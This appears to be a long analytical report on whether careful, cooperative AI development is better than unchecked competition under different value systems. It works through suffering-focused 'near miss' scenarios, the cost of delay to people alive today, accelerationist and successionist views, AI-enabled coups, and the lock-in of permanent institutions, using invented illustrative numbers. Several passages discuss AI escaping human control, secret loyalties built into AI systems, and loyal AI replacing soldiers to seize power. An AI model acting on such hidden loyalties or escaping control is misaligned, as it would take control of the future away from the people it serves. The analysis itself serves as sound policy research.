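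Gloor estimates that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe not involving AI would have about an 80% to 93% chance of only delaying space colonisation, so preventing all such catastrophes would make colonisation 10% to 20% more likely. Such a catastrophe might also leave a more violent world, which is a reason to prevent it, but he tentatively concludes that this doesn't fully offset the added risk of suffering in space. He stresses how uncertain this is. He also argues that people with downside-focused views should not increase the risk of extinction, because morality includes respect for other people's life goals as well as compassion.

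### An AI that is almost right

Careful work on alignment could cause suffering if it nearly succeeded. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create minds except as tools. But an AI trained to value happy minds might create as many as it could and, by getting something wrong about them, make them suffer.

In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this a *near miss* and gives two examples. In the first, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates enormous numbers of minds with depression, anxiety or other illnesses. In the second, an AI has a perfect description of what humans value, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the AI works to bring about whatever humans consider worst. Tomasik calls the second a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, since programmers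 can guard against such errors with repeated checks and independent teams.

People make similar mistakes. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. One staff member meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account. A reply full of gibberish would have done no harm. In another of Tomasik's examples, some Buddhists buy captive birds to free them, so hunters trap more birds to sell. Hunters wouldn't trap birds for this purpose if nobody cared about the birds.

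A reversed goal is much worse for someone who wants to prevent suffering than for someone who wants to create happiness. Most possible futures contain very little happiness or suffering compared with what an AI could create. An AI that tried to minimise happiness would therefore have little to destroy, but one that tried to maximise suffering could make things vastly worse. Tomasik supposes that the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. On his deliberately simple calculation, teaching an AI to oppose suffering would then do more harm than good if the chance of a reversal were above one in a million.

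Other near misses could happen without a programming error. Gloor worries that people might permanently give an AI a definition of suffering so narrow that it ignored simple digital minds or the characters in its owners' games. A hostile AI could also threaten people to pressure an AI that cared about them, but it would have no reason to do so if the other AI cared only about paperclips.

Neither Gloor nor Tomasik is sure that near misses would be worse on the whole than complete failures. Gloor thinks the vast majority of near misses would contain no more suffering than a typical future with misaligned AI. Tomasik points out that an AI that created unhappy minds by mistake might still have learned enough about human values to avoid torture. It might also be wrong about what makes a mind conscious, and so create fewer conscious minds than a fully aligned AI would. The argument that near misses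 are worse therefore depends on a small number of extremely bad cases.

### How likely would a near miss have to be?

Suppose a suffering-focused view gives a future without suffering a score of 0. It scores the competitive baseline at −50, successful careful development at −5 and a near miss at −1,000. These numbers are invented. If careful development leads to a near miss with probability p and otherwise succeeds, it is better than the baseline when

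−5(1 − p) − 1,000p > −50

which simplifies to 995p < 45, so p must be below about 4.5%.

| Assumption | Baseline | Successful care | Near miss | Care is better if the chance of a near miss is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −50 | −5 | −1,000 | 4.5% |
| Uncontrolled AI creates few minds that suffer | −10 | −5 | −1,000 | 0.5% |
| Careful people still allow a lot of suffering | −50 | −40 | −1,000 | 1% |
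| Near misses are milder | −50 | −5 | −200 | 23% |
| The AI's goal is reversed | −50 | −5 | −50 million | About one in a million |

The limit may depend less than it seems on whether computers can host suffering. If there is only a 10% chance that they can, and all the suffering in the example is digital, every score shrinks to a tenth and the limit stays at 4.5%. The limit changes if some of the suffering is biological. For example, if the −5 came from people and animals, it would stay the same while the baseline shrank to −5, and careful development would no longer have an advantage to justify the risk of a near miss.

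The calculation also understates the case for careful development, because it assumes that competition never produces a near miss. Companies in a race do some alignment work, so they too could get alignment almost right. If competition had a 3% chance of a near miss and was otherwise worth −50, its expected score would be −78.5, and careful development would be better as long as its chance of a near miss was below 7.4%.

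More care can make a near miss either more or less likely. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, which describes how tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. There is almost no chance of a near miss without alignment research, because nobody has aimed the AI at human values, and no chance with perfect research, so the risk is highest somewhere in between.

A simple model shows what this curve could look like. Suppose developers have to get ten things right, each with the same independent chance of success. If they get all ten right, the outcome scores −5. If they get exactly one wrong, there is a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster that scores −1,000. Every other outcome scores −50, the same as the baseline.

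| Chance of getting each thing right | All ten right | Exactly one wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | −50.4 |
| 90% | 35% | 39% | −52.7 |
| 99% | 90% | 9% | −13.6 |

In this model, improving from 50% to 90% makes the future slightly worse on the suffering-focused view, even though full success becomes far more likely. Improving further to 99% makes it much better. If developers in a race would reach 90% anyway through their own safety work, people who fear near misses have a strong reason to want more care. If they would reach only 50%, an agreement that improved their work a little could do harm. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, or whether real mistakes are independent, as assumed here.

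### What if careful people don't care about suffering?

The score of −5 for successful care is probably the most optimistic number in the example. It is based on the assumption that people who can make AI do what they want also want to prevent suffering.

Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt this. He also wants to reduce suffering, and he is replying to Gloor's essay. He argues that every source of suffering on Gloor's list could also arise if humans colonised space with advanced tools. They might use sentient workers, run cruel simulations or carry the rivalry between the United States and China beyond Earth. He considers human-led colonisation much more likely than colonisation by an AI that had escaped human control.

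Vinding doubts that one AI system could overpower everyone else, since its opponents would have specialised software of their own and probably more information. To illustrate the disagreement, he divides Gloor's argument into eight steps that must all hold. The whole argument has a 77% chance of being right under the high probabilities he attributes to Gloor, and about a 0.000004% chance under his own. Even someone who gave each step a 75% chance would give the whole argument only a 10% chance.

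Multiplying eight probabilities is a fair way to judge a scenario that needs all eight steps, but people could lose control of AI in other ways. Gloor, for example, considers a future in which many AI systems compete and their economy gradually drifts away from human goals, with no single system in charge. Vinding's examples of AI progress are mostly programs that play games such as chess and Go, and AI systems have since become far more general. This gives less reason to share his doubts about how broad their abilities could become, but it doesn't weaken his argument that rivals would have powerful systems too.

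If Vinding is right that humans will probably stay in control, human values matter more than Gloor's essay suggests. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* makes the related argument that aligning powerful AI with today's values would risk "preserving and amplifying our present moral blind spots". The meat producer with a perfectly obedient AI, described earlier, would be an example. In the calculation above, a score below −50 for successful care would make competition the better choice even if near misses never happened.

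Some people therefore want to put more effort into widening moral concern than into alignment. Alignment is likely to attract money and talent anyway, because humans have selfish reasons to make AI obey them, while hardly anyone has a selfish reason to protect a digital mind. Vinding adds that greater concern for neglected beings would be useful both now and later, whether or not AI escapes control. But changing a society's attitudes may be harder than solving a technical problem, and later generations could change them back.

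This argument is about where to put extra effort, and someone can accept it without thinking that careful development does harm. A person who spends their career campaigning for digital minds could still prefer that AI companies test their systems properly. Vinding's reply and the case for wider concern together suggest that care could bring little benefit unless people's values also improve, but neither shows that carelessness would be better.

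Wider concern could also make a near miss worse. If an AI reversed human values, persuading people to care about insects would give it a reason to torment insects. In Tomasik's less extreme example, an AI tries to create happy minds and fails. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by this crude measure the AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. If people had taught it to value cows, it might fill space with unhappy cows. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a human would consider that worse than unhappy humans. Tomasik still suspects that it is quite good for people who can study such problems to care about suffering. He is less sure about trying to write that concern directly into an AI.

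### Which kinds of care can suffering-focused views support?

Gloor expects alignment research to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they try hard to avoid them. He reserves "exceptionally positive" for careful development without arms races.

In *Common ground for longtermists*, Tobias Baumann (2020) looks for projects that suit people who mainly want a flourishing future as well as people who mainly want to prevent the worst ones. Large conflicts are bad for both groups because they make extinction and extreme suffering more likely. Both would also rather decide through careful reflection what civilisation should do than leave it to blind economic forces or Darwinian competition. Both have reasons to improve political systems and keep cruel people out of power, because a cruel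 leader who controlled a stable world dictatorship might become impossible to remove.

Baumann's list also includes extending moral concern to animals and possibly digital minds. He is writing about effective altruists who want to improve the long-term future, and he acknowledges that their views are uncommon in wider society. So his list is good evidence that two camps within one movement can cooperate, but it doesn't show that a meat company or a nationalist government would join them.

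Avoiding conflict between powers with advanced AI has the strongest support. Such a conflict could lead to threats against sentient beings, and it wouldn't necessarily stop the winner from colonising space. The case for preventing a nuclear war before advanced AI exists is less certain for someone who counts only suffering, because Gloor estimates that preventing such disasters makes colonisation more likely. Baumann replies that preventing them may also improve political stability, and that if humans died out, aliens with worse values might colonise the same region of space.

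Suffering-focused views can also fully support safeguards aimed at near misses. Developers could make AI systems *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down, which leaves more time to find mistakes. Gloor thinks early systems shouldn't attempt a complete description of human values, because an error in that description could be disastrous. He suggests first building an AI that has limited effects on the world, prevents arms races, and gives people time to think. But an AI strong enough to do that would give its controllers a lot of power, so it would need other safeguards against abuse.

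These views can also support protecting digital minds, as long as the protection doesn't rely on giving an AI a simple instruction to maximise their happiness. Developers could look for signs of suffering before they make millions of copies of a system. Tomasik would also rather not speed up research that tries to create conscious machines, because he thinks society should become more humane first. He imagines violent video games whose makers advertise that the enemies are conscious.

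Other kinds of care are harder to accept on these views. A shelter programme or a plan to settle other planets might be carefully run and still mainly increase the number of future beings who could suffer. Alignment research that brings AI closer to human values but ignores near misses might help or harm, depending on where it falls on Tomasik's curve.

People with flourishing views can accept most of the safeguards too. If 1% of the people in an otherwise happy future were miserable, almost everyone would want to help them, but few would want to prevent the other 99% from existing to do it. Someone who wanted as many happy lives as possible might accept even a safeguard that delayed a happy civilisation by fifty years, because the future is so long.

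## Which other views could lose from care and cooperation?

Caution takes time, and about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, someone who cares only about people alive today might prefer a fast race to a slow agreement. Others might welcome whatever competition produces, or have goals that other people's success would undermine. The powerful could also strike a bargain that ignores everyone who has no part in making it.

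### What does delay cost people alive today?

A *person-affecting* view, in the sense that matters here, is concerned with people who already exist and sees no gain in creating new ones.

The figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It amounts to about 62 million deaths a year. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so roughly 0.75% of them die each year. The share of today's population that would die during a five-year delay is

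1 − (1 − 0.0075)⁵ = 3.7%

If AI would have saved nearly everyone who dies during a delay, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about the share of people who die waiting. The required reduction is slightly smaller than that share, because some of those people would have died in the catastrophe anyway. For example, if launching today carries a 20% risk, each person has an 80% chance of surviving. After a five-year delay, the risk must be below about 16.9% for each person's chance to be higher.

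A ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of 7.3% of people alive today, and a twenty-year delay would lead to the deaths of 14%. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the share who would die because of a five-year delay would fall to 1.9%.

These averages don't show how sharply the young and the old disagree. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, so they lose very little from a five-year delay. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year has only a 59% chance of living through the delay. If launching today carries a 20% risk, this person is better off with a launch today, even if five more years would make AI perfectly safe.

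Bostrom adds that sick and poor people have more reason to want AI early, because they have less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to shorten the best delay.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Someone who only wanted to live as long as possible would then accept any risk x for which

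(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom gets much less extreme results when people can wait for AI to become safer. Suppose the remaining risk falls by 10% each year. The best wait is then about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. The best wait is shorter if safety progress is very slow, because there is little to gain from waiting, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

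But these results depend heavily on a death rate that is too high for the next few years. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which is more than three times the actual rate. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, but his model applies the same death rate every year. As a result, about 12% of people alive today die during a five-year delay in his model, compared with 3.7% at the actual rate.

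His formula makes it easy to see how much this matters. Let m be the annual death rate before superintelligence, n the rate afterwards, and r the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m − n) ÷ (m + r)

or immediately if it is already lower. The table keeps Bostrom's other assumptions, with the risk falling by 10% a year, and changes only the death rate.

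| Annual death rate while waiting | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom) | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1% | 8.0% | 8.6 years | 17.3 years |
| 0.75% | 6.0% | 11.4 years | 20.1 years |

The waits in the last row are somewhat too long, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise. Even so, at a starting risk of 20%, using a realistic death rate lengthens the best wait from months to many years.

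The difference is smaller if people are impatient. In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes that people value a benefit 3% less for each year they wait for it, and that life after superintelligence is twice as good. At a starting risk of 20%, he finds that launching at once is best, but with a death rate of 0.75%, the best wait is 2.4 years.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before its full release. In one of his examples, where the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

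Unchecked competition would make even that pause difficult. Bostrom estimates that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so one that stopped for 1.3 years would lose its lead unless its rivals stopped too. People who care only about those alive today therefore have a reason to want an agreement to pause, as long as the pause is short and starts at the right time. A permanent ban would be much worse for them.

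### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for higher incomes. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year.

Suppose that running advanced AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If death counts as a loss of six years' consumption, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and people should stop at once.

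As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and another year of life is worth more dollars. At an annual extinction risk of 1%, they should stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which Jones measures by a number called *risk aversion*. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, and people should run AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

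Longer lives change the answer much more than money does. In a second model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction when people first use it. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and the death rate falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. In the model, the value of extra years of life has no such limit. A person-affecting case for speed should therefore rest on medicine, since a bigger economy adds little to it.

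The 29% is a limit on using AI at all. It doesn't show that people should rush, because they might get the same medical benefits a few years later at a lower risk. Jones points out that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. Houlden corrected the results in August 2025 after finding an error in the code, and the corrected version shows that a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

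Careful development also includes spending on safety, which needn't cause delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year would be justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. He reasons that Americans implicitly value avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 each, more than a year's income per person.

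### Do people care only about their own survival?

Many people would reject a large risk of extinction even if taking it raised their life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for counting people's well-being but largely ignoring what they want. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030.

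Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves out these wishes. Bostrom replied that he was studying one part of a more complex moral view, not the view he would endorse overall. He also noted that people want their parents to live, which favours speed.

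Others in the discussion disagreed about how much ordinary people care about future generations. One cited a survey in which people didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead, and that hardly any politician would be indifferent if everyone became infertile but lived out happy lives. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens and leave large debts to later ones.

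Fairly ordinary concern for the future can be enough to justify a delay. Suppose waiting five years to launch advanced AI would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 82%. An average person's own chance would fall from 80% to 79%, because they might die of other causes during the wait, so a purely selfish person would launch now. Anyone who cared about humanity's survival at least about half as much as their own would wait.

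For people who count all future lives equally, delay causes almost no loss. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes human extinction less likely. If civilisation could last a billion years, a five-year delay would lose only 0.0000005% of that time. The person-affecting loss of 3.7% is about seven million times larger. Even a ten-million-year delay would be worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

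Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Unlike a patient offered surgery, people can't refuse a superintelligence that someone else launches. He thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Asking for it would take time and some cooperation between countries, while companies in a race have no reason to ask.

The people who decide whether to deploy AGI may be the most willing to take risks. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole. An elderly ruler who expected to die within a few years could have a rational but purely selfish reason to launch a dangerous system.

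### People who welcome what competition selects

Some people don't want humans to decide the future. The philosopher Nick Land, who inspired much of the movement called accelerationism, treats technology and capitalism as a single process that is escaping human control. He wrote in *Meltdown* (1994) that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future," but he didn't see this as a reason to stop the process.

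*Effective accelerationism* (e/acc) is a more cheerful movement that began online in 2022. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, its founders describe a natural tendency towards civilisations that capture and use more energy, and they want people to help it along. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", so they would accept machines as humanity's successors.

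Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, takes a similar position on succession. Introducing his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he wrote that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI".

Someone with such a view might value the competitive process itself, whatever it leads to, or might value it because they expect it to produce wise, curious and happy successors. One way to tell which is to ask whether they would still want competition if they knew it would fill the universe with unconscious machines.

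A successionist might score a competition-shaped future at 80, a negotiated future at 60, misaligned AI at 50 and rule by a few at 10. With the invented probabilities from the start of the report, unchecked competition is worth 58.5 to this person and careful cooperation 49.5, so they lose from restraint. If they then learn that the winners of competition would probably have no experiences, they might lower their score for the competition-shaped future from 80 to 20. Competition is then worth 31.5 and careful cooperation 40.5.

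No such discovery would change the mind of someone who values the competitive process itself. If they give 100 to a competition-shaped future and 0 to everything else, competition has an expected value of 45 for them and careful cooperation 15.

Most people who call for faster AI seem to base their view on a prediction. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". This is the person-affecting argument again, and whether it holds depends on how much danger a delay would remove.

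Even if succession by machines is inevitable, humans can still influence what the machines are like. A successionist who wants conscious successors has a good reason to find out how consciousness works before the handover, which takes patience that a race discourages. Sutton's position is therefore compatible with care, though not with an agreement to keep AI under human control for ever.

### When more for everyone is worse for some

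An agreement can give every group more resources and still leave some of them with less of what they value. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik illustrates this with two Stone Age tribes. One thinks the Earth is beautiful as it is, and the other wants to change it to serve human needs. The first tribe gets its way as long as neither can do much to the landscape.

Now suppose both tribes become wiser and more capable. Even if the preservationists gain more than their neighbours, they have no use for their new abilities, because nature was already as they wanted it. The other tribe can now clear the forest, so the preservationists are worse off although both tribes have more resources.

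Tomasik replies that wisdom also helps the tribes make a deal, in which they could agree on modest development and protect the rest. Without wisdom, the developers might start a war and, if they won, clear everything. The preservationists would still prefer the Stone Age, but the deal would be better for them than a war.

People who want to leave nature alone today are in the same position. Their preferred outcome, in which nobody builds advanced AI or expands industry, isn't one of the two being compared. Under unchecked competition, companies would build data centres and mines wherever it was profitable. An agreement could at least set aside forests and oceans, and a richer society could easily afford to do so. Only someone who hoped a race would end in the collapse of industrial civilisation would have a clear reason to prefer the race, and even then a misaligned AI might use up the forests.

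Similarly, a community that only wants to preserve its own traditions can ask for a protected place in a settlement. Prosperity may still harm it by giving its young people more attractive reasons to leave, but competition would offer them the same temptations without protecting those who stayed. A community that wants *everyone* to follow its traditions conflicts much more seriously with its neighbours.

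That conflict is strongest for people who want their own nation, race or religion to rule the others. Drexler accepts that abundance doesn't satisfy a desire for power over other people, and an agreement to share influence prevents the outcome they want.

How such a group judges an agreement depends on how much it dislikes equality. Suppose it scores ruling others at 100 and being ruled at 0, and has a 20% chance of winning a race, so the race is worth 20 to it. If it scores equality at 30, it should accept the agreement. If it considers equality as bad as defeat, it should prefer the race however small its chance of winning, because the agreement is worth nothing.

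The risk of extinction does little to change this. If there were a 50% chance that misaligned AI would destroy everyone, the race would still be worth 10 to a group that scored equality at 0. The danger could give the group a reason to compromise only if it thought extinction was worse than equality. Most nationalists presumably do think so, since they want their people to survive. But movements that sought domination have attracted millions of followers, so we can't dismiss this view as purely hypothetical.

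### Those who have no seat at the table

Animals and digital minds can't refuse an agreement, so governments that all permit factory farming could reach one that satisfies them all and changes nothing for hens. The models above also leave out animals and digital minds. Bostrom deliberately sets aside digital minds that might matter morally and counts only people who exist now.

The best argument for competition here is that it leaves the question open, whereas a powerful and lasting agreement might lock in today's attitudes just before people would have improved on them. An agreement among the great powers of 1750 would probably have protected the slave trade, since several of them profited from it.

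Rivalry between states has also given persecuted minorities somewhere to go. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, many French Protestants fled to the Netherlands, England and Prussia, whose rulers wanted skilled workers. A single set of rules for the whole world would leave a small group with no such refuge.

But competition doesn't reliably protect these groups. Host countries welcomed the refugees of 1685 partly because they needed their skills, and a ruler whose machines did all the work would have less reason to take refugees in. Animals have nowhere to flee, and competition gives farms little reason to treat animals well, or owners to treat digital minds well, unless customers will pay for it.

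Competition may not leave the question open for long either. If one company or country wins the race, its values could become as permanent as any set by treaty, and nobody else would have had a say in them.

Whether later generations can change an agreement matters most for those it excludes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, with enough time for debate, most people will come to support strong protection for digital minds. A permanent agreement written today might have only a 5% chance of including that protection, and the winner of a race might have a 10% chance of providing it. With these invented numbers, a permanent agreement is worse for digital minds than competition, and a revisable one is better than both.

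Extra time helps only if concern for others grows. Tomasik considered what would happen if the United States slowed its technology and China, which he thought cared less about animal welfare, did not. Animals might lose slightly if China gained more control over the future. But he guessed that faster technology worldwide would do much more harm, and that China could reach the American level of concern within a few decades. That level still permits factory farming, so reaching it wouldn't be enough.

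Small moral minorities are better placed than hens because they can speak and vote. A group that cares about insects could ask for a minor concession that burdens others very little, such as research on whether insects feel pain. In an unchecked race, the group would have no one to ask. But a majority that needs nothing from the group can ignore the request, so the group depends on rules that protect minorities even when they have nothing to trade.

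### Which of these views refute the claim?

People who value competition for its own sake lose from restraint whatever the facts turn out to be, and so do people who think equality with their rivals is as bad as defeat. Like the sadist and the power maximiser, they are counterexamples to the literal claim about *every* value system. Land's view has too few followers to refute the weaker claim about widely held views, but the desire to dominate may be common enough to do so. An old or dying person who cares only about their own survival is also likely to lose if care delays AI by several years.

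Under most of the other views, care and cooperation have a smaller advantage over unchecked competition. People who care about everyone alive today gain from a delay if the added safety saves more lives than are lost while waiting, but they lose if the delay continues after safety research has stopped making progress. Successionists who want conscious and happy successors have reasons to support careful development, and people who want nature or their own traditions left alone can gain from a settlement that protects those things.

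Advocates for animals and digital minds can't give a single answer, because an agreement that nobody could later change might be worse for those beings than competition. A hen has no view of how the future should go, so harm to her doesn't strictly refute a claim about value systems. An agreement could therefore satisfy every widely held human value system and still be a disaster for her.

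## Could restraining competition make the future worse?

Governments and companies can try to cooperate, but they may not succeed, and a failed attempt may leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. The choice is therefore between competition and an attempt to restrain it that might fail.

Suppose an attempt has probability q of succeeding. Success is better than competition by an amount G, and failure is worse than competition by an amount L. The attempt is worthwhile when

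qG > (1 − q)L

which means that q must be above L/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 5, the chance of success must be above one third. If failure costs nothing, any chance of success is enough.

Each value system has its own G and L, so people who agree about the odds can still disagree about whether to try. The table compares two kinds of failure, using the invented scores from the start of the report. In the first, a small group takes over the institutions meant for cooperation, and the probabilities are the same as before. In the second, careful developers slow down and careless ones don't. The assumed probabilities are then 5% for a negotiated future, 45% for misaligned AI, 35% for a competition-shaped future and 15% for rule by a few.

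| | Gain from success | Effect of a takeover by a small group | Chance of success needed | Effect of careful developers falling behind | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing view | 27 | +15 | Any | −7 | 21% |
| Suffering-focused view | 17 | +5 | Any | +0.5 | Any |
| Religious community | 12 | −6 | 33% | −7 | 37% |

A plus sign means that even the failed attempt is better than competition. On the flourishing view, a takeover is better than competition because the new rulers would still prevent some disasters and might create many happy lives. On the suffering-focused view, nothing is lost when careless developers lead, because misaligned AI is better than a future shaped by competition. Both results would change if people who hold these views expected worse from the rulers or the AI.

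### Giving someone the power to stop competition

Rivals who dislike a race can agree to end it, but a power maximiser would refuse. Carlsmith thinks the usual answer is to stop such agents from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. That might mean banning anyone from creating them, or enforcing limits on space colonisation, population growth, new technology and military power.

He finds this frightening and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority with this task would have to decide, before they had harmed anyone, whose values might become too competitive. It could use the same powers against a peaceful opposition party or a new religion.

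The authority would also have to monitor its own officials. Carlsmith points out that selection happens at many levels, including inside any system that tries to prevent it. Officials who wanted power for its own sake might win more promotions than their colleagues and end up running an authority meant to stop power maximisers.

Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint, at least on power maximisers. An audience member said this sounded like the targeted limits that liberal democracies already put on capitalism, and Carlsmith largely agreed. But citizens of a democracy can vote out a government that goes too far, or move abroad, and a world authority with its own machines might leave them neither option.

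Assadi gives a similar warning about world government, one of his three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that the rulers of a totalitarian world state would never see a better-run country that might make them doubt their own system. They could also let the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. Stagnation might even help them, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime. Assadi suggests that coordination among many states may be more promising.

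AI could also make it easier to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy and design weapons.

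A policy that limited the most advanced AI to one approved project would make exclusive access more likely. Competition carries the same risk if the winner gets far enough ahead, and a company in a hurry has less reason to let outsiders search its systems for hidden loyalties. So L should include only the additional risk of tyranny from attempting restraint. That risk depends heavily on whether the attempt puts development under one authority or leaves it spread among several that inspect each other.

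For some value systems, whether to restrain competition would depend on the additional risk. Suppose people with the suffering-focused view expect rule by a few to be cruel and score it at −100 instead of 30. Competition is then worth 13 to them, successful cooperation 17, and a takeover −34. Compared with competition, success gains 4 points and failure loses 47, so attempting cooperation needs a 92% chance of success to break even.

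Success gains so little because the example assumes that successful cooperation raises the chance of rule by a few from 15% to 25%. If better safeguards kept it at 15% and those 10 percentage points went to a negotiated future instead, success would gain 21 and the attempt would need a 69% chance of success. People who fear a cruel dictator most can therefore reasonably reject one plan for cooperation and support another.

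### Agreements that nobody can change

Tyrannies have always ended eventually, but AI might change that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The claim is that people could do this if enough of the world's economic and military powers wanted to, not that they will.

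Past regimes fell for reasons that might no longer apply. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. An army may join a rebellion, and leaders die and may be succeeded by people who want something different. A world institution run by loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies and no mortal staff. If it suspected that its systems' values had changed, it could start up an original copy and ask whether that copy approved of current policy.

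Digital copying would also protect the founders' instructions from gradual corruption. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. With copies in different countries, and eventually on different planets, the instructions would survive a local disaster.

Finnveden and his co-authors think such an institution might need only enough surveillance to prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle space beyond its reach. A strict worldwide agreement on AI might require some of the same powers.

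They are less certain that anyone could keep an AI system's values fixed while it learned new things. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions that change with experience. But a very cautious institution could avoid the problem by stopping technological progress, or even philosophical debate, so that its systems never encountered a question its founders hadn't answered. Anyone hoping AI would cure their illness would lose a great deal, even if the rulers were kind.

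A world without competition might also stagnate by accident. Assadi mentions Hanson's suggestion that legal systems, software and companies seem to decay with age, as living things do. Today a new company can replace one that has become slow and wasteful, but nothing could replace a world government. Carlsmith worries about guilds and monopolies, which do their work badly and keep out anyone who would do it better. A peaceful civilisation might also lose to aliens who had never restrained their own competition. Carlsmith thinks we may well have no such neighbours, because life could be extremely rare.

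Competition does not protect against lock-in, though. If society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it can never leave, the chance that it has done so is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. Finnveden and his co-authors use similar reasoning to argue that society will probably make some of its features permanent eventually. The danger is that either an agreement or the winner of a race could make them permanent before people have had time to think.

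Some permanence may also be useful. Many groups would like to ban certain weapons or protect basic rights permanently, and a society that made nothing permanent might later be taken over by someone who locked in something terrible. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests institutions that resist change except through processes people endorse in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. So the danger depends on what an agreement makes permanent. A permanent rule that no one may seize sole power leaves later generations free to protect digital minds, but a permanent definition of who counts morally might prevent them from doing so.

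### When only the careful slow down

An agreement can also fail because only careful developers follow it, a danger Tomasik raises in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of finishing first. The careful one's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless one's has a 40% chance, so the overall risk is 25%. The careful developer then slows down and cuts its own risk to 5%, but its chance of finishing first drops to 30%. The overall risk is now

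0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40% = 29.5%

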